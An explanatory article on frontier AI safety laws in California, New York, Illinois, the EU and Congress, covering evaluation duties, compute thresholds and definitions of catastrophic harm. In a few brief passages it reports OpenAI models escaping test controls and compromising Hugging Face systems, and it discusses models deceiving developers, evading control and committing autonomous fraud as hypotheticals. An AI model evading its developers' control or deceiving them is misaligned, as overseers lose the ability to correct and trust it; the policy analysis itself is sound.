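# Pre-deployment safety evaluation requirements for frontier AI models and their compliance costs

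## Frontier models, safety evaluations and the laws that require them

A pre-deployment safety evaluation is the testing and analysis an AI developer does before releasing a model to judge whether it could contribute to mass casualties or very large-scale damage. The leading developers began doing these evaluations voluntarily. The European Union has required them from developers of the most advanced models since August 2025. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they assess these risks and what they found. New York and Illinois have passed laws modeled on California's that take effect in January 2027, and several bills are pending in the US Congress.

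### Frontier models and training compute

These laws concern a small class of systems. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI models trained on a broad range of data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in the online AI legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York uses the same threshold, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version printed before final passage, repeats California's definition almost word for word. The EU's AI Act singles out general-purpose models with "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10^25 operations. CSET (2025), a research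 centre at Georgetown University, includes models as old as GPT-4 in this class.

An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication. The usual abbreviation is FLOP, for floating-point operation. It counts steps, and so differs from FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so an engineer can estimate the total before training starts:

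training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs on each parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore uses about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the American threshold. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N is the number of active parameters.

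The other way to count operations starts from the hardware. If a developer runs 25,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40% of that peak in practice, the cluster performs 10^19 operations a second. It reaches 10^26 in ten million seconds, or about 116 days. This method is often more practical for the state laws, because they count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many trial answers and learns from their scores, and the simple formula leaves out the computation used to produce those answers.

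Compute measures a model's scale and is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. It appeals to legislators because a developer can know the figure before anyone tests the model.

### How a safety evaluation differs from a benchmark

A performance benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of problems, in mathematics or programming for instance. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, and customers use them to choose one. A safety evaluation may include benchmarks, but it starts from a harm, such as the release of a biological weapon. The evaluator identifies which steps towards that harm a model might make easier, then tries to determine how much the model would help someone who intended to cause it.

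Besides benchmarks, the EU's guidance mentions red teaming and human uplift studies, according to CSET. Red-teamers act as adversaries and try to get dangerous help from the model. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it with only the resources they would otherwise have, such as a search engine, and researchers compare the results. The comparison matters because a model can score well on a biology exam but add little to what a search engine offers, or score poorly and still help a novice past a practical obstacle that no exam covers.

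Developers also want high scores on performance benchmarks and will use careful prompts, extra tools and further training to get them, whereas on a test of dangerous abilities a low score is more convenient. A low score may mean only that nobody tried very hard to draw out the most the model can do, which evaluators call elicitation. Without serious elicitation, failure at a dangerous task is weak evidence that the model is safe.

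Unlike a benchmark score, a safety evaluation should also end in a decision, so the developer has to settle beforehand which results would lead it to add safeguards or hold the model back. Companies that follow the EU's code choose for themselves how much risk to accept, but they must fix the criteria in advance. CSET argues that this prevents them from adjusting their tolerance as a release approaches.

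Developers write such thresholds into a safety framework, a standing policy for assessing and reducing severe risks across their models. SB 53 uses the term "frontier AI framework", defined as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A transparency report covers a particular model, and the developer must publish it at or before release. The largest developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and the results. California lets companies put this material in a system card or model card, the technical description that many laboratories already publish with a new model.

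### Why testing comes before release

The main argument for testing a model before release is that some releases cannot be undone. A company that runs a model on its own servers can later add a filter, suspend an account or withdraw the model. But if it publishes the model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, anyone can download a copy, strip out the safeguards and run it privately, and the company cannot change or withdraw that copy.

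California legislators faced this difficulty in their first attempt at a frontier law, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). Its shutdown duty covered only models that developers "directly control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Critics still called the duty technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Regulators in Brussels can now ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). That could work well for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it could end the official downloads and do little about the copies already in circulation.

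A flaw in a hosted model may cause harm before anyone finds it. Incident reporting, another main instrument of these laws, begins only after something has gone wrong; California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. This is tolerable for many products, because the early failures are small and the manufacturer learns from them. But the state laws are concerned with single events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion worth of property, and it is too late if regulators learn only after one has happened.

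Pre-deployment testing will still miss some problems. Users of a popular model try things that testers did not think of, and developers keep changing their models after launch. The EU's code therefore provides for monitoring after release, and California requires a new report when a developer deploys a substantially modified version.

Release is also an awkward point at which to require evaluation, because developers usually start using a model before then. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and excludes sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation. By the time a model is deployed, the developer's staff may have used it for months to write code and run experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI models, chiefly one kept for internal use, escaped the controls on a cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, as OpenAI reports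 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The laws partly address risks that arise before a model is released. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they review risks before extensive internal use. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of those risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. New York will require similar summaries. In the EU, a company must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties before training began, but the California legislature left those out of SB 53.

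### From voluntary policies to law

The major developers already had safety frameworks when California passed SB 53. The legislature acknowledged this in its findings, but said that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. CSET, summarising the state of practice in mid-2025, reported that companies had almost universally left acceptable levels of risk undefined, and cited a review in which fewer than half the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can monitor and enforce.

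Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a frontier model safety law, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), the bill would have required developers of large models, and the companies that supply the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The veto led to an expert working group, whose report led to SB 53, a narrower law that relies mainly on disclosure.

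*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Regulating too early may entrench ineffective policies, but regulating too late leaves people exposed. SB 53 therefore lets developers design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies some means of checking it. The approach depends heavily on those bodies' ability to check, and the report concedes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

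The EU had already legislated more directly through its AI Act, which requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and mitigate systemic risks. A Code of Practice sets out how to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed.

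Other states followed California. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois also adopted California's basic structure but added a yearly independent audit of large developers (National Law Review, 2026). SB 1047 had also required audits, but SB 53 dropped that requirement.

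Federal vetting of frontier models has so far been voluntary. A June 2026 executive order allows officials to vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before public release, if the developer agrees (PBS, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to submit new models for government review (The Decoder, *Trump’s new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*).

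The most developed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author, is rewriting the bill so that it would not override more protective state laws, but she had not released the full text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, the Republican co-author. A more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).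 Any bill still pending when the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Measure | Decision | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | None | Office of the Governor of California |
| Code of Practice, EU | Published 10 July 2025 | AI Act duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | CSET; European Commission |
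| SB 53, California | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force from January 2026 | AGORA |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Davis Polk |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois | Signed 6 July 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027, with most duties from 2028 | National Law Review |
| FRONTIER Act, US Congress | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Not passed | Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte |

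Each law's definition of harm determines what a developer must look for before a release. California's law, SB 53, leaves open how well the developer must look. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill sets no particular standards and simply has developers explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks. California's legislators said they wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier the expense, and New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its law, on top of whatever they spend on testing.

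## How the laws define critical harm

California, New York and Illinois define "catastrophic risk" in the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in the incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

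SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), used the term "critical harm" and set the financial threshold at $500 million. The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept the term but raised the threshold to $1 billion and specified a number of casualties. SB 53 used the term "catastrophic risk" instead. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), California's legislators narrowed the definition to meet opponents' concerns. They also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into it and added several exemptions.

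New York then repealed its original text and adopted California's definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois followed with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to the other two. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) warns of a growing patchwork of state AI laws, but developers have only one definition of critical harm to work with. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, mostly follows the states' definition. Its main change, in the text introduced in July, is to the clause on weapons.

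| Element | SB 1047 | Original RAISE Act | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois act | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Financial loss | At least $500 million, except for CBRN weapons | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
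| Single incident | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | Expert-level assistance with a CBRN weapon | Assistance "not publicly available" with a CBRN or cyber weapon |
| Cyberattack | On critical infrastructure, by the model or on its precise instructions | Only as an autonomous crime | Any target, if the model acts without meaningful oversight | Any target, if the model acts without meaningful oversight |
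| Other autonomous conduct | Any crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Any crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion or theft | Murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Evading control | Not a separate route | Not a separate route | A separate route | A separate route |
| Catch-all | Other grave harms of comparable severity | None | None | None |
| Contribution | Caused or materially enabled | Caused or materially enabled | Materially contribute | Materially contribute |
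| Exclusion for public information | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exclusion for lost share value | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### Size and the single-incident rule

The states' threshold counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 31 would exceed it. SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties". Its clause on CBRN weapons also had no alternative threshold based on financial loss, whereas under SB 53 a biological attack that killed nobody could still qualify if it destroyed more than $1 billion worth of property.

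The later laws count damage to property, "tangible or intangible". Stolen money and destroyed data would probably count, but it is less clear whether a company could include sales lost while its systems were down. SB 1047 referred simply to "damage" and provided for annual inflation adjustments to its dollar amounts. The newer thresholds are fixed, so with inflation the laws will gradually cover smaller losses. At 3% inflation a year, $1 billion in ten years' time will be worth about $744 million in today's money.

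None of the laws defines what counts as a single incident. If someone releases a virus once and it kills people over several months, that is presumably one incident, and the same may be true of malware that spreads from one company to thousands. It is much harder to count incidents when a thousand copies of a model each commit a separate crime. SB 1047 largely avoided the problem because it covered a "series of cyberattacks" and its clause on autonomous crime did not require the damage to come from one event. The blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* summarised the threshold as $500 million in damages from "related incidents".

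### How the model causes the harm

Under the state laws, the test for help with weapons is its quality ("expert-level assistance"), while under the FRONTIER Act it is whether someone could get the help elsewhere (assistance "that is not publicly available"). Suppose a model helps a novice past a failed laboratory step with a practical tip that any technician knows but nobody has published. The federal bill would cover this help, but the state laws might not, because the tip may not be expert-level.

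In other cases, the state laws may cover more than the FRONTIER Act. Suppose a new model gives expert-level help that people can already get from a rival's model that anyone can download. The state laws would still cover the new model, but under the FRONTIER Act its developer could argue that the help was publicly available. The bill's separate exclusion for public information bars developers from citing other foundation models, but its clause on weapons has no such limit.

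The gap is larger for cyberattacks. The state laws cover an attack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal has a model write the attack code but chooses the target and directs the operation, the attack falls outside the definition, even if it causes billions of dollars in damage. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave "precise instructions" for such an attack, provided the target was critical infrastructure. The FRONTIER Act would close much of the gap by adding cyber weapons to the CBRN list, so that helping a human attacker could count.

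Other autonomous conduct counts only if it would be a crime had a human done it. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act included any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The current laws list only murder, assault, extortion and theft, which includes obtaining money by deception. If a model running a chemical plant ignored repeated alarms and a leak killed 60 people, a human who did the same might be guilty of manslaughter, which is not on the list. The leak would count only if the conduct amounted to one of the listed crimes or the model had evaded control.

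Under the state laws and the federal bill, evading control is a catastrophic risk only if it could lead to the stated loss. A model that copies itself to an outside server and then does nothing further has evaded control without causing a loss on that scale, but its developer would still have to consider what it might have done next.

The incident reporting rules have a lower threshold. Under the text of SB 53 at AGORA, loss of control is a "critical safety incident" if it causes any death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls also counts, even if nobody is hurt, if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to cases of actual harm.

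Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, any loss of control would be a critical safety incident. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 would probably qualify. Under California's law, an escape that caused no injury would qualify only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that met the conditions above.

### Contribution and foreseeability

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act covered harm that a model "caused or materially enabled". The current laws require only that the developer's activities "materially contribute" to the harm, which seems easier to meet. For example, if a model saved a trained chemist two months of work on a weapon the chemist would have made anyway, the model contributed to the attack but arguably did not enable it.

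According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of SB 1047 defined a "hazardous capability" as one that could enable a harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. This is close to what an uplift study measures. The current laws contain no such test, although the exclusion for public information has some of the same effect.

The original RAISE Act also set three conditions for harm inflicted by a person rather than directly by the model. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer must have been able to prevent or reduce the harm by reasonable means. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes these conditions as limits on liability that SB 53 lacks. New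 York dropped them when it amended the law, though a developer there can still argue that someone else was responsible.

A catastrophic risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but no law attaches a probability to either word. A developer could argue that a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people is not material, even though it means 100 expected deaths, about twice as many as an incident that is certain to kill 51. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act referred to an "unreasonable" risk, which suggests weighing the risk against the model's benefits. The FRONTIER Act makes that comparison explicit by defining adequate mitigation as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

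### What the definitions exclude

The most important exclusion in the state laws covers risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. It would apply if a model repeated a passage from a chemistry textbook, but probably not if the model combined fragments from 50 papers into a working procedure and corrected their mistakes, because that procedure did not exist in similar form before.

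SB 1047's version excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a model the bill covered. The bill didn't cover smaller models, so a developer could have cited one of them as the public source. SB 53 prevents this by ruling out all foundation models as sources. Without this rule, once one company had released dangerous information through its model, every later developer could have treated that information as public.

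The original RAISE Act had no exclusion for public information. Read literally, it would have covered a weapon made with instructions from a library book, as long as the model had materially enabled the attack. That condition would often have had the same effect as an exclusion, since it is hard to argue that a model enabled an attack that public information would have enabled just as well.

Lost share value is the other exclusion with large practical consequences. If an attack costs a company $200 million in repairs and its shares lose $3 billion, only the $200 million counts under the current state laws and the FRONTIER Act. Without this rule, the damage from an attack on a large listed company could pass $1 billion within minutes because investors panicked. But the rule excludes some real losses, because a fall in the share price may reflect customers who will never return.

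The current laws and the federal bill also exclude lawful activity of the federal government. Neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE Act mentioned such activity in its definition of harm. Another exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This condition matters for AI agents, which nearly always work through other programs. A developer cannot rely on the exclusion just because a separate tool carried out the final step.

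### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's definition has no minimum death toll or financial loss. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale.

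A developer that follows the safety chapter of the Code of Practice must assess four risks for every covered model: CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks. Harmful manipulation, which has no equivalent in the American definitions, means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The Code's concept of loss of control is also broader than the American one, because it covers people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, whether or not anyone is injured.

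A developer in Europe therefore cannot dismiss a risk on the grounds that it would probably harm 40 people rather than 51. The disadvantage is that the developer must decide for itself, without a set figure, how much harm is serious enough to affect a release.

### Three hypothetical cases

These definitions apply mainly to risks that a developer should foresee before release. Checking whether each law covers the risk of a particular event makes it easier to see how the definitions differ.

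Suppose a man with no scientific training uses a model to make a toxic gas and releases it in a shopping centre, killing 60 people and seriously injuring nobody else. The laws of California, New York and Illinois cover this if the model gave expert-level help that was not publicly accessible in similar form. They do not define a chemical weapon, but a toxic gas made to kill people would be an obvious example. The FRONTIER Act would cover it if the help was not publicly available. SB 1047 probably would have as well, since it is hard to see how 60 deaths would not count as mass casualties. The original RAISE Act would not, because it required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries. In the EU, the developer must assess the risk of chemical attacks whatever the number of victims.

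If an AI agent acting alone shut down an electricity grid, causing $700 million in damage to equipment and data but injuring no one, SB 1047 is the only American measure that would have covered the attack. The loss would exceed the bill's $500 million threshold, and the grid is critical infrastructure. The current state laws, the FRONTIER Act and the original RAISE Act all set the threshold at $1 billion. If the target were a clothing retailer, SB 1047's clause on autonomous crime could have applied instead.

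If the grid operator's shares also lost $600 million in value, the total loss would be $1.3 billion, but only $700 million would count under the current laws. The original RAISE Act covered damages to "rights in money or property" and did not exclude share value, so New York's attorney general could have argued that the attack passed the threshold. The $700 million figure gives a developer little reassurance, because a model that can do this much damage to one grid might do more to a larger one, and the risk of that larger attack could be foreseeable and material. Under the EU's Code, the developer would have to assess the risk as a cyber offence.

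Suppose a model working without supervision tricks 400,000 people into sending it $5,000 each, for a total of $2 billion. This is theft by false pretense, which is on the list of covered conduct in the current state laws and the FRONTIER Act, and the total is twice the financial threshold. But if each deception is a separate incident, the largest loss is $5,000 and none of these laws applies. Prosecutors could argue that one model running one campaign is a single incident, and the wording does not settle which reading is correct.

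SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act had no single-incident rule and would probably have covered the frauds if the model had acted with little or no human involvement. Their clauses on autonomous crime would not have applied if a criminal gang had run the campaign and used the model only to write the messages. The EU's Code could cover both cases as harmful manipulation, given the number of people targeted.

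### The objection that the terms are too vague

Critics of these laws often complain that nobody can test a model against words such as "material", "meaningful" and "expert-level". If novices completed 30% of a dangerous procedure with a model's help and 20% without it, two competent evaluators could agree on those numbers and still disagree about whether the model would materially contribute to an attack. Gluck notes that the original RAISE Act, like SB 53, did not explicitly require particular tests.

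California's statute describes the outcome to guard against, and each large developer must set its own thresholds and turn the definition into a testable threat model. Legislators also replaced some of the vaguest language with numbers. For example, "mass casualties" became more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

Letting developers choose their own thresholds is reasonable for a disclosure law, though they may choose lenient ones. SB 53 does not forbid the release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk. It penalizes developers for failures such as not publishing the required documents, misleading the public or departing from their own frameworks, and it protects reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that honestly misjudges whether a risk is "material" is unlikely to break the law for that reason alone.

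The objection was stronger against SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, because both prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could have violated either one just by misjudging a vague term. SB 1047 relied on "reasonable care", a standard that courts already apply in negligence cases without a list of approved tests. But those courts can usually look to an industry's established practices, and frontier developers had few in 2024.

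Legislators could have avoided some of the uncertainty with a sentence or two, especially about what counts as a single incident. California's Department of Technology must annually review the definitions that determine which models and developers SB 53 covers, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. Regulators in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their laws in annual reports.

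### Diffuse and gradual harms

Other critics think the definitions leave too much out. They cover sudden disasters that kill people or cause costly damage, but most of the harm from AI may take other forms, such as widespread fraud, discrimination in hiring, political manipulation, or psychological damage to people who confide in chatbots. Governor Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data.

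California's legislature deliberately kept SB 53's focus narrow. In the law's findings, it called for "targeted interventions" and named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the dangers it had in mind. The law's duties add to those in other laws, so a company that follows SB 53 must still follow rules on fraud, discrimination and consumer safety. Small harms also produce victims and complaints early, so regulators have a chance to respond before the total becomes enormous.

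This reply works well for the $2 billion fraud, which is already illegal and would lead to thousands of police reports, but less well for harms that no existing law addresses. If governments and companies gradually handed so many decisions to AI systems that people could no longer take back control, there might be no incident to report and no crime to prosecute. The clause on evading control would not apply either, because people would have given up control willingly.

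Covering such harms would make the definition harder to apply. SB 1047's catch-all for "other grave harms" might have reached some of them, but it was the part of the bill that gave testers the least guidance on what to look for. The EU's approach of naming further risks, such as manipulation, is easier to work with, although developers still have to decide what level of manipulation is unacceptable.

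## Which developers and models the rules cover

Legislators can use three kinds of threshold to decide which companies must follow these rules: the computing power that went into a model, the money a developer spent, or the developer's revenue. Most laws combine two of these. Because a company can be high on one measure and low on another, laws with similar aims can cover different companies.

### Compute, spending and revenue

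California, New York and Illinois define a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The revenue need not come from AI. Only large developers must publish a safety framework.

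According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, California legislators first set the revenue threshold at $100 million to avoid "over-burdening" startups. They later raised it to $500 million. Revenue is a rough guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but it is little help in judging how dangerous the company's models are.

SB 1047 and the original version of New York's RAISE Act instead covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million in compute to train, at market prices for cloud computing. Using market prices meant that a company with its own chips couldn't avoid the rules by counting only its electricity costs. New York's bill also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

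At first, the two thresholds would have covered mostly the same models. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP on 25,000 chips for 116 days takes about 69 million chip-hours, which costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. At $1 per chip-hour, it costs $69 million, and the model falls below the financial threshold. As computing got cheaper, SB 1047 would have exempted ever larger models, and its yearly inflation adjustment would have widened the exemption further.

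A pending federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, revives the $100 million test. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers an operator that offers the system to others only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. A new model could therefore be on sale for months before the bill covered it.

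The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but its provider can try to persuade the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its benchmark performance and number of users. The EU does not consider revenue or spending in either case.

### The tiers in the FRONTIER Act

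The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also starts at 10^26 FLOP, then sorts developers by revenue and "AI-related development expenditures" over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in these expenditures. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in expenditures. Each tier carries the duties of those below it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, and only very large developers must hire an independent verification organization.

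The expenditures include any money attributable to AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", which would cover researchers' salaries and safety testing as well as computing. A purchase counts whether accountants treat it as an expense or an investment, so a developer that buys $1 billion worth of chips for training may reach the spending figure immediately. The definition does not list the cost of running a finished model for customers. Many companies use the same chips for training and for serving customers, and the definition gives no method for dividing the cost between the two.

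*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that paid for serving customers, but even if only 25% of the total counted toward the highest spending threshold, Anthropic would pass that threshold within about a year at that rate.

Under the bill, developers would have to check their tier on the first day of each month, whereas their status under the state laws depends on the previous calendar year. Both the bill and the state laws include affiliates when measuring a developer's size, so a startup with no income can count as large if a rich company controls it. The bill's definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a parent company that owns the startup directly, which looks like a drafting error.

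These figures come from the July text, and Trahan's rewrite may change them.

| Law or bill | Test for the model | Test for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million in compute | None |
| Original RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million in compute, with a separate rule for distilled models | More than $100 million spent in total on compute for frontier models |
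| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Large: more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can designate others | None |
| FRONTIER Act bill (July text) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Large: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. Very large: more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
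| AI Kill Switch Act bill | More than $100 million in compute | At least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous year |

### Fine-tuned, distilled and open-weight models

Thousands of companies adapt models that others have trained. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a frontier developer is a company that has itself used enough computing power to reach the threshold. A company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it using little computing power is therefore not a frontier developer, even though the resulting model took more than 10^26 FLOP in total.

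Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a fine-tuned model counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and passed a compute threshold, initially 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If it fell short of either threshold, the model was a "derivative", and the original developer kept some responsibility for what it could do. That responsibility was a large part of the open-source community's objection to the bill.

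The current wording leaves a gap when two companies each do part of a model's training. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and a second company trains it further with another 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The finished model exceeds the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but neither company has used that much compute itself. Regulators could argue that the first company's training counts towards the second company's total, since the laws include "the original training run" in the sum, but the second company would have a strong counterargument.

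Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The first company would already be over that threshold. The second used about 22%, so it would not be.

Distillation, or training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is a harder case because the smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. The original RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have no such clause.

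The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, count the computation used to generate synthetic data toward the total for the model trained on it. This can reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP before a smaller model has begun training on the data. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with one trillion active parameters performs about 10^25 FLOP to write five trillion tokens.

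None of these laws exempts open-weight frontier models. The AI Act excuses open-source providers from some paperwork, but not if their model poses systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a developer that had offered a model only through its own servers would have to publish a new transparency report before letting people download it.

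### Universities

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research. California has no such exemption, and neither do the FRONTIER Act's definitions. The AI Act excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research.

For now the exemption makes little difference, because few universities could pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. But a private university with a teaching hospital can easily take in more than $500 million a year, which is enough to meet California's revenue test. If a company or government donated the computing time, a single large research project could make the university a large frontier developer, with the same duties as OpenAI. It would almost certainly fall outside the higher tiers of the FRONTIER Act, which also require at least $1 billion in AI spending.

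### Four hypothetical developers

Every law in the table below would cover a large developer that has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, spent $40 billion on AI development over three years, and taken in $35 billion over the same period, including $20 billion last year. The developer would fall in the highest tier of any law that has tiers.

A startup has raised $3 billion and spent $2 billion of it on development. Training its model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $280 million in compute, but the startup's revenue was $20 million last year and $30 million over three years. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have treated it the same as a giant company. The current state laws and the FRONTIER Act treat it as an ordinary frontier developer, although its model could be as dangerous as a giant company's.

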